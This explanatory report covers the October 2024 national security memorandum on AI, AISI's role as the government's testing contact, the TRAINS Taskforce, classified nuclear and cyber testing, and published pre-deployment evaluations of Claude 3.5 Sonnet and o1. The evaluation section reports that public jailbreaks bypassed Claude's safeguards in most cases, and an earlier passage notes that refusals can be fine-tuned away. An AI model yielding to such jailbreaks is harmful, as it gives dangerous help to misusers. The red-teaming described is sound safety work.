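# The TRAINS Taskforce and the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

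## Why did the memorandum give AI companies a single contact in government?

On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on artificial intelligence. Part of it divided among US agencies the work of testing advanced AI models for dangers to national security. Twenty-seven days later, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) formed the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies that would do such testing together, with AISI as chair. AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's announcement of the taskforce, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, tied it directly to the memorandum.

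Before any agency could test a company's unreleased model, somebody had to ask the company for it. Biden gave that job to AISI.

### Origins

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI of October 30, 2023. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and a deputy White House chief of staff 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on AI (Federal Register, 2023). The memorandum had to cover, in particular, how defense and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and how the government should deal with adversaries' use of it. Section 4.8 did not mention AISI, which did not yet exist, or the testing of commercial models before release. The drafters added both under the section's general aim of a coordinated approach to AI's security risks.

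The government already had AI work to coordinate across departments. Section 4.4 of the same order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate how far AI could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary had to involve the Energy Department and consult private AI laboratories. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was about to build its own testing body.

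Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, according to *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023), a Reuters report from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Department of Commerce (2023) said AISI would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and help develop testing standards. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

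By the following summer, the institute had a plan that looks a lot like the one Biden later signed. *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Kelly, 2024), a set of slides dated June 11, 2024, listed a new government capability to directly test frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability). The initial focus was on capabilities that could threaten national security, and the institute would share its feedback with developers.

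On August 29, 2024, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. So AISI was already in contact with two of the most important AI companies when Biden named it the companies' main contact in October. For this reason, the trade publication MeriTalk called the institute "ahead of the curve."

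### Why test privately built models at all

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the administration's reasons in a speech on the day the memorandum came out, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024). He said that public money and public research had given the government early influence over nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI. He added that experts disagreed widely about what would come next, and that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities.

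Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extended this argument in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum. He argued that the government neither builds frontier models nor is their main customer, since the companies sell mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments. A defense ministry knows what a new fighter jet can do because it wrote the specification and paid for the jet. The US government did not have that role with frontier models, so it had to ask the companies what the models could do.

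In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco observed that technology companies know a great deal about AI, while the government knows more about foreign threats from states or terrorists. A developer can measure whether its model answers chemistry questions well, but is much less able to judge whether those answers would help a weapons program.

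Sullivan was concerned about AI's dangers, but he also wanted national security agencies to adopt it faster. He argued that "uncertainty breeds caution," meaning that officials who doubt a system's reliability are slow to use it. He compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. He said that earning trust would require, among other things, testing the most advanced systems before their public release.

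### What AISI became

Subsection 3.3(c) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made AISI the "primary" government point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing, both before and after a model's release. Commerce also had to establish an "enduring capability" to lead the government's unclassified safety testing before release. The contact role was wider because it also covered models already on the market.

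Commerce would lead tests covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without a person directing it. The Energy Department kept the lead on nuclear risk. Where appropriate, testers also had to look at privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other civil rights questions. Geoffrey Gertz, another contributor to the CNAS commentary, welcomed this but thought such tests would work better if the United States had a comprehensive federal privacy law.

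Much depends on three words in the subsection.

Testing was voluntary, so a company could decline a test without breaking any rule and could release a model without a certificate from AISI.

*Unclassified* testing uses no secret information or facilities, so testers can discuss what they find with a company's engineers, few of whom are likely to hold security clearances. But Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, pointed out that unclassified assessments have obvious limits for a risk such as nuclear proliferation, and that governments hold much of the specialized data that could make a model more dangerous in an adversary's hands. For this reason, other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, had orders to develop classified tests alongside AISI's unclassified ones.

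*Pre-deployment* means before the developer releases the model to the public, when it can still easily change the model or add safeguards. After release, millions of people may be using the model, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the developer cannot take them back.

The White House defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition set no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so the models it covered would change as the field advanced.

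### AISI's own orders

Subsection 3.3(e) turned the role into five tasks. The calendar dates below follow from counting forward from October 24, 2024.

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks for general capabilities | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
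| Carry the government's warnings about a model to its developer | Standing duty |
| Report to the President | 270 days (July 21, 2025), then at least yearly |

The instructions for the two-model test were the most specific. AISI had to assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, or automate the building of other models able to do these things. It could also assess other risks it identified. Before a model's release, AISI would send the results and any suggested fixes to the national security adviser, the developer and, as appropriate, other agencies. But AISI only had to "pursue" the tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could comply fully without testing anything if no company agreed.

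The guidance concerned dual-use foundation models, the executive order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. It had to explain how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyberattacks, and how to address social harms such as harassment and impersonation. It also had to explain how to design safeguards against misuse, check that they work, and manage risk from before development through release. The law firm Covington noted that NIST had already released a first public draft on misuse risks in July 2024, so AISI had earlier work to build on.

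The benchmarks were for science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. Withers justified testing these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, by pointing out that models in late 2024 struggled to keep working usefully toward a goal over long periods. He argued that progress on this one general weakness could transform autonomous hacking, weapons experiments and military research all at once. A test for bomb-making knowledge alone would not detect that progress.

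The memorandum comes closest to explaining the single contact where it makes AISI responsible for passing on warnings. If AISI or any other agency concluded that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, AISI would be the primary channel for telling the developer and passing on recommendations. Subsection 3.3 gave AISI no power to delay a release or require a change.

In its yearly report, AISI had to summarize its own findings and those that others had shared with it, state whether it had judged any fixes necessary and how well they worked, and assess whether the available testing methods were good enough. AISI would send the report to the President through the national security adviser. The subsection did not require AISI to publish it.

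### Where the role stopped

The memorandum's primary contact for AI companies was not their only one. Subsection 3.3(d) left every agency free to evaluate AI systems it was thinking of buying, including before their public release, so a company selling to the government could still face several sets of testers.

The same subsection kept AISI out of judging whether AI was fit for the government's own national security work. The agency that wanted to use the system made that decision, under a separate framework that the White House published the same day. This division of labor makes sense, since a standards institute is poorly placed to approve a targeting or intelligence tool, but it also left the users to assess themselves. In FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the administration's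 policy on this ground, saying that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". His complaint was about transparency and independent oversight in general, but the one body with a government-wide testing role had no part in that oversight.

The memorandum's closing provisions weakened its orders a little more. All the orders depended on Congress appropriating the money, and nobody outside the government could sue to enforce them.

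### The case for one civilian contact

The administration's main reason was trust. In its fact sheet for the memorandum, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House reasoned that Americans must know when they can trust AI systems, so industry should deal with an office whose technical experts understand the technology. It also promised "strengthened and streamlined mechanisms" between AISI and the defense, intelligence and energy agencies.

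The fact sheet comes closest to an argument about duplication with the word "streamlined." Without a designated contact, Homeland Security might approach a developer about biology, the National Security Agency about hacking and Energy about nuclear weapons, each with its own terms for access to a new model. The White House described subsection 3.3(c) as giving "additional clarity" on who does what. A company can also act more easily on one warning from a known office than on three that conflict.

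Companies had some reason to prefer a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency as their contact in government. Their public reaction is consistent with that preference, though it is weak evidence for it. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, praised the memorandum and highlighted AISI's role in a statement that FedScoop reported. He also asked officials to keep working closely with industry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also counted empowering AISI among the memorandum's "commendable actions" in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024).

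### Doubts in late 2024

In the CSET collection, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the Georgetown center, wrote that AISI was the natural hub for this work but doubted that it could handle the workload. He counted eight deliverables due within a year for which AISI was fully or partly responsible, and noted that the institute "lacks significant funding and staff". Until then, he wrote, it had only produced guidance and best practices. Now it also had to test models, build benchmarks and manage relations between agencies, which takes more bureaucratic than technical skill. He found the division of work between AISI and expert agencies such as the National Security Agency unclear. He also thought that vendors whose products a government buyer had dropped might complain to AISI because it was the official contact, a result the drafters may not have intended.

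Sullivan asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements and reported signs of support from both parties. The orders took effect without that money.

Shehu, Kirkpatrick and Singh (2024), three scholars at George Mason University, warned in *Four Takeaways from the US National Security Memorandum and Framework* that companies would weigh participation against competitive pressure, with possibly uneven results. They argued that the government needed "carrots and sticks" if testing was to stay voluntary. The memorandum offered expert feedback as a modest incentive, but no penalties. The Future of Life Institute wanted to go further and replace voluntary commitments with compulsory requirements.

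The evening before the release, a reporter raised much the same concern with officials, asking whether the administration would make the companies' promises binding. A senior official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024). That fairly describes what a president can do alone. Biden could tell agencies whom to send to the companies, but a general duty on the companies to give them access would have needed legislation.

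AISI's legal basis had the same weakness. On that call another official described the memorandum as "a formal charter" for the institute, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* cited the phrase as a sign of AISI's new standing. But Commerce had created AISI at the President's direction, without an act of Congress, and the charter was another presidential document, so a later president could withdraw it unilaterally.

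Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before a presidential election and 88 days before the end of his term, so every dated task in subsection 3.3(e) fell due under his successor. The day after the signing, Chilukuri warned that any deadline past January 20, 2025 would depend on whether the next administration took it up. After Donald Trump won, Covington told its clients that he had promised to rescind Executive Order 14110, but that it was unclear whether he would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum.

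## What did the memorandum order the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to do?

In subsections 3.3(f) and 3.3(g) of NSM-25, Biden ordered agencies that already held secrets about weapons and cyberattacks to develop classified tests to complement AISI's unclassified ones.

The memorandum gave most of the AI testing to two agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, was to test for cyberattack risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and materials, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI shared a slower effort on chemical and biological weapons. Other defense and intelligence agencies had almost no part in the testing. The Defense Department had a consulting role on the chemical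 and biological tests, and neither subsection on the testing mentions the CIA.

| Agency | Order | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks | 120 days | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy (NNSA) | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it | 180 days | April 22, 2025 |
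| Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 210 days | May 22, 2025 |
| Energy | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 270 days | July 21, 2025 |
| Energy | Report to the President on its nuclear evaluations | 270 days, then at least yearly | July 21, 2025 |
| Homeland Security | Advise on chemical and biological tests and help interpret the results | None | Standing duty |
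| Every agency that conducts or funds AI safety tests | Share the results with AISI | 30 days after each test | Standing duty |

### Cyberattacks

NSA's tests had to show how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if somebody misused it. A skilled hacker can break into a poorly defended network without AI, so a tester would learn little from seeing a model do the same. The tester would want to know whether the model lets the hacker finish in an hour instead of a week, or lets a beginner do it at all. Biden left the method to NSA but required the tests to be "rapid" and "systematic", which suggests a standard procedure that NSA could repeat on each new model.

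The order went to NSA's AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in September 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he wanted the center to use foreign intelligence and contribute to methods for evaluating AI security. His stated goal was the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. NSM-25 added a different kind of work, since a commercial model that helps criminals write malware may never be used on a government network. The center still exists, but NSA (2026) called it the Super Intelligence Security Center in an October press release.

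CSIS described this part of NSM-25 as an order to AISI to work with the center, but the text puts NSA in charge and requires it to coordinate with AISI. Subsection 3.3(f) required NSA to build the ability to test models but set no deadline for testing any particular one. It also did not require a yearly assessment of the results like those that AISI and the Energy Department had to submit to the President.

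### Nuclear and radiological risks

The memorandum gave NNSA much more detailed orders, perhaps because the agency had already started testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, six months before Biden signed the memorandum. Red-teaming means trying to draw harmful behavior or capabilities out of a model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

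Biden told NNSA to "seek to develop" its testing capability, a softer instruction than NSA's, but he specified what it should contain:

- facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use nuclear secrets and classified information about threats
- automated evaluations, which NNSA would update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model
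- technical and legal tools for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether they came from the government, from a company or from a public release of the weights

Classified testing depends on the transfer tools. NNSA cannot put nuclear secrets on a company's servers, so the model has to be brought to where the secrets are kept. A company will hesitate to hand over its weights, since anyone who stole them would have the model. Both sides need a secure connection or copy, and an agreement about who may access it.

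By April 22, 2025, the Energy Department had to use this capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and abilities. It had to finish within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA at the right classification level. A model had to arrive by March 23 for testers to have the full 30 days before the deadline. The order refers to "a frontier AI model", so evaluating one model was enough.

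The testers had to examine the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of material) or other changes that could improve its performance. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain a great deal of information about them, which testing only that version would miss. Someone who obtained the model's weights could train the refusals away.

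### Restricted data

Testing AI models for nuclear risks needs its own legal arrangements because a separate law governs nuclear secrets. Most government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" is classified without such a decision. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the statutory definition as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category.

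Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson examine what this "born secret" rule could mean for AI. Their main precedent is a 1979 case about Howard Morland, a writer who used public sources and interviews to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that combining public facts in a new way could reveal a secret, and a court temporarily blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article. Language models also combine public facts in new ways. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's output could be restricted data even if its training material contained no secrets, and that if a model's weights are public, the weights themselves might be restricted data too.

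This is a legal argument by analogy. The 1979 ruling was preliminary and not binding, as they acknowledge, and the Act's penalties for communicating restricted data depend on intent to injure the United States or reason to believe the information will be used that way. Still, the argument explains why an ordinary testing laboratory could not do this work. If a model gives a correct answer about weapon design, the transcript of the test may be secret as soon as the model produces it. Even marking the answer right or wrong could reveal a secret. The people, computers and records must all be cleared for restricted data from the start.

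The memorandum required the Energy Department to report to the President, summarizing each nuclear evaluation, judging whether its methods were good enough, and recommending any corrective action, including steps needed under the Atomic Energy Act to keep restricted data from getting out. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill introduced in 2026, would have the department run a national program to test advanced AI for nuclear risks. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill counts the generation of restricted data as an "AI nuclear incident".

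### Chemical and biological weapons

The Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations of chemical and biological weapons risks, in consultation with the Defense Department and others, and share it with the national security adviser. They had to consider which tests to run and in what order, how to protect sensitive information, and how to keep the testing going over time. Sixty days later, the Energy Department had to have a pilot project with the experts and facilities to carry out such tests, though neither order required anyone to test a model.

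The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development". The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, but it has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. A secret government project that asks an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and then checks whether the advice works, could look like a weapons program to outsiders. Checking the advice in a laboratory might come close to being one. This concern may partly explain the slower timetable, although the memorandum gives no reason for it. Another possible reason is that no single agency knows as much about biological and chemical weapons as NNSA knows about nuclear weapons.

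The Energy Department seems to have seen itself as the leader of this work. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the signing, lists among the department's orders a duty to coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. The memorandum describes a smaller role for the department, assigning the roadmap to three agencies jointly.

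The remaining orders in subsection 3.3(g) were mostly about biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists them. For example, several agencies had to support, within 240 days, the use of AI and powerful computers for defensive work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The National Science Foundation had 180 days to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together on voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data that someone could misuse.

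### Who tests what

Put together with AISI's own role, the orders produced this division of labor:

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | AISI | Energy pilot, following the joint roadmap |
| Harmful autonomous behavior | AISI | No agency named |

The Energy and Commerce departments had already agreed to much of this. Their officials signed the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) in July and August, though the departments announced it only on October 30, six days after Biden signed NSM-25. Under the agreement, Energy leads both classified and unclassified nuclear tests and also performs chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads other unclassified tests, as well as negotiations with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments.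 The agreement is not legally binding, provides no money and does not include NSA.

The agreement also limited what AISI could learn. Energy would share classified results only with Commerce staff who had security clearances and a need to know. NSM-25 similarly required agencies to share results with AISI only as far as classification rules allowed. An AISI employee without a clearance might therefore learn that a model had a problem but not what the problem was.

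Companies face the same barrier, but they can still receive useful information. After a year of testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, NNSA gave the company a set of risk indicators. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that these help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic could build on the indicators without seeing the secrets behind them.

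### A worked example: 60 days to reach AISI

Suppose a company makes a new model available to NNSA on day 0 and plans to release it on day 45. NNSA takes its full 30 days for the initial evaluation and finds that the model gives advice good enough to be dangerous on one step of weapon design. The sharing rule then gives NNSA another 30 days, until day 60, to send the result to AISI.

On day 45 the company releases the model. AISI, the government's main channel for warning developers, may still know nothing, even though no agency has missed a deadline. The company would have to wait until day 60 to be sure of getting the warning before release. If it then needed three weeks to build and check better safeguards, the release would move to day 81. The 30 days start only when NNSA can use the model in a classified facility, so any time spent getting it there comes before day 0.

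These deadlines are maximums. NNSA could call AISI on day 30, and its orders required "close coordination" with the institute. NNSA could also speak to the company directly, since AISI was only the primary channel. But the deadlines alone did not guarantee a warning before release, and subsection 3.3(f) did not require NNSA or NSA to test models before release. NSA's test had no 30-day limit. A later executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access before a company shares certain models with other trusted partners, all of which would be used by an evaluation on NNSA's schedule.

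### Spying and the government's own AI

NSM-25 also gave these agencies many orders that had nothing to do with testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

Some of the orders were meant to protect the American AI industry from foreign threats. The National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days, until January 22, 2025, to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot these threats. The Director's office also had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

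Other orders concerned AI that the government itself buys and uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence office had 30 days to form a working group on procurement. NSA's director had 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems. This was in addition to NSA's task of finding out whether commercial AI could help hackers.

### No order to create a taskforce

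The public text of NSM-25 contains no order to create a testing taskforce. Subsection 3.3 repeatedly directs agencies to coordinate with AISI, but it does not establish a group, name a chair or require meetings.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden gave the chief AI officers of 11 departments and agencies 45 days, until December 8, 2024, to form an AI National Security Coordination Group. The officers from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to co-chair the group, which had to harmonize policies on AI in national security systems, including how agencies evaluate it. Commerce was not one of the 11, although agencies that belonged to the Committee on National Security Systems could also join. The group also had to set up a committee on hiring AI talent. Biden did not assign the group, the talent committee or the procurement working group to test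 companies' models before release.

The classified annex also contained orders, since section 6 required agencies to report on what they had done in response, but its contents remain secret. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) reported that, according to senior officials, the annex primarily addressed threats from adversaries. An order to set up a group for testing American companies' models would fit poorly with that focus, though nobody without access to the annex can rule it out.

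## How did the TRAINS Taskforce put the orders into practice?

AISI announced the TRAINS Taskforce on November 20, 2024, as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. NIST said the effort "operationalizes the whole-of-government approach to AI safety" that the memorandum had directed. By that description, Biden had ordered the approach but not necessarily the taskforce, and the memorandum's public text contains no order to create one.

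The members promised to contribute experts, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. NIST gave no dates or targets for this work and named no models. Trump had won the election two weeks earlier, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted doubts about the future of AISI, which chaired the group.

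### Members and their orders

Most of the first members already had a part in testing under subsection 3.3 of the memorandum, but two did not.

| First member | Part in testing under subsection 3.3 |
|---|---|
| AISI (chair) | Voluntary unclassified tests and contact with companies |
| NSA | Classified cyber tests |
| Energy Department and ten national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological tests, and a chemical and biological pilot |
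| Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Advice on chemical and biological tests |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | None by name |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | None by name |

The last two belong to departments with related orders. The Defense Department was to be consulted on the chemical and biological roadmap, and NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, had biosecurity tasks. CISA is a less obvious case. In the memorandum, the White House (2024) told it to keep applying AISI's guidance to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, but did not tell it to test models.

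The ten laboratories are among the 17 that the Department of Energy runs. NIST named them in the version of its announcement that the department posted. The list includes the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and more general research centers such as Argonne and Oak Ridge. NIST did not list NNSA separately, but the three weapons laboratories work for it.

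The taskforce's risk areas also differed slightly from the memorandum's. Both included nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks. NIST added critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which were not among the tests Biden had listed, though he had allowed AISI to assess other risks it identified. NIST did not mention autonomous malicious behavior, which Biden had ordered AISI to test, but the "and more" at the end of NIST's list may have covered it.

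NIST expected the group to grow, and in a May 4, 2026 update to the announcement it reported participants from more than 10 agencies, without naming the new ones. The original list had five departments, or at least seven bodies if NSA, CISA and the others are counted separately, so the size of the increase depends on which count is used.

### How members take part in a test

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten participating laboratories, chose as its representatives Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce would let AI safety experts evaluate models before deployment and help determine whether people could use them for harm. Hodas expected the group to find strengths and weaknesses in new models that would show which safeguards they needed. Five weeks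 after the launch, both were describing plans rather than completed tests.

More detail emerged on May 5, 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as AISI had become, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with AI companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the arrangement roughly as follows:

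1. A company gives CAISI access to a model, sometimes before its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
2. CAISI evaluates the model. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified environments.
3. These evaluators regularly give feedback through TRAINS, which CAISI convenes.

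By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not released. NIST credited these to CAISI, not the taskforce, and did not say how many involved other agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the taskforce would let officials from across government test the models, but NIST's wording could also describe a forum where specialists discuss tests that CAISI runs. No public document establishes which description is accurate.

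Taskforce membership did not guarantee access to a model either. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the public. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that NSA and CAISI had access to it but CISA, which helps defend civilian networks against hackers, did not. All three belonged to the taskforce at its launch.

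### The orders and the public record

The table compares the main testing orders with what agencies and companies have made public. "Not public" means that no published source shows the work, though an agency may have done it in secret.

| Order | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: pursue tests of two frontier models before release | Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Documented, with a question about the Claude test |
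| AISI: issue guidance for developers | Second draft in January 2025, no final version | Partly documented |
| NNSA: build nuclear tests and evaluate a frontier model | Long-running tests of Claude, no detailed results | Partly documented |
| NSA: build rapid classified cyber tests | Help with the o1 test and later use of Mythos models, no published method | Partly documented |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI: write a chemical and biological roadmap | None | Not public |
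| AISI and Energy: report to the President | None | Not public |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI tested both models with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute. The two institutes ran separate tests on each model during a limited period before its release. They asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientists examine it as it worked. They also ran the same tests on similar models for comparison.

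The results come from two NIST reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 19, 2024) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (December 18, 2024). In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same exercise.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
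| "Apprentice" level cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither Claude nor OpenAI's o1 was far ahead overall. Claude solved 13 of AISI's 40 cyber challenges, one fewer than the best model it was compared with. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could solve. In the machine learning test, a score of 0% meant no improvement to the model, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

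The biology results were less specific. Claude did about as well as its rivals on multiple-choice research questions and, in most cases, clearly worse than human experts. But it sometimes beat the experts when AISI gave it bioinformatics software. Such software also helped o1, especially with questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing a model alone would therefore have underestimated what a user with ordinary scientific software could get from the model.

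AISI and the UK institute also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards. AISI used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and they worked in most cases. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

These scores were rough. The upgraded Claude scored 57% on the machine learning test in the first exercise, but in the second, where it was one of the comparison models for o1, no comparison model scored above 49%. Either the institutes had changed the test or its setup, or scores varied a great deal between runs. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their setup to help it recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and called both sets of findings preliminary.

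Whether AISI met its target of testing two models depends on how one reads the order. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on October 22, 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and AISI had shared its findings with the company before the release. An addendum Anthropic made to its own documentation that month confirms that the testing took place before deployment. If the order only required AISI to complete two such tests by April 22, 2025, Claude counts. If AISI had to do the work after October 24, only o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, clearly counts among the published tests.

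The strict reading seems more natural, but the choice of reading matters little because the order only required AISI to "pursue" tests, and AISI may have done other tests by April 2025 without publishing them.

The o1 test is also the best public evidence of the cooperation that TRAINS was meant to produce. Experts from NSA and CISA helped AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from NIH and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. All four belonged to the taskforce. NIST's summary of the earlier Claude test credited only the staff of the two institutes. But the o1 summary did not mention TRAINS, and OpenAI released the model 15 days after the taskforce's launch, so the agencies had probably begun working together before AISI announced the group.

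### Guidance for developers

Five days before Biden left office, AISI published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of its guidelines on misuse. According to a Federal Register notice, the draft has two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse. They cover the two dangers that the memorandum had directed AISI to help developers measure.

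NIST (2025) invited comments on the draft until March 15, 2025, which left AISI 38 days to finish it before its deadline. No final version appears in the public record.

### Nuclear testing

NNSA was already red-teaming Claude when Biden signed the memorandum, and it continued afterward. The most detailed account is from Anthropic, which used NNSA's list of risk indicators to build a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones.

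Because NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with NNSA, they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA to check. They repeated this cycle to make the classifier more accurate. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

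These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about weapons, whereas Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. A classifier that raises no false alarms on harmless test prompts can therefore still raise some among millions of ordinary conversations. This happened when events in the Middle East led users to discuss news about nuclear weapons. Anthropic cleared these cases by using another tool to review several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

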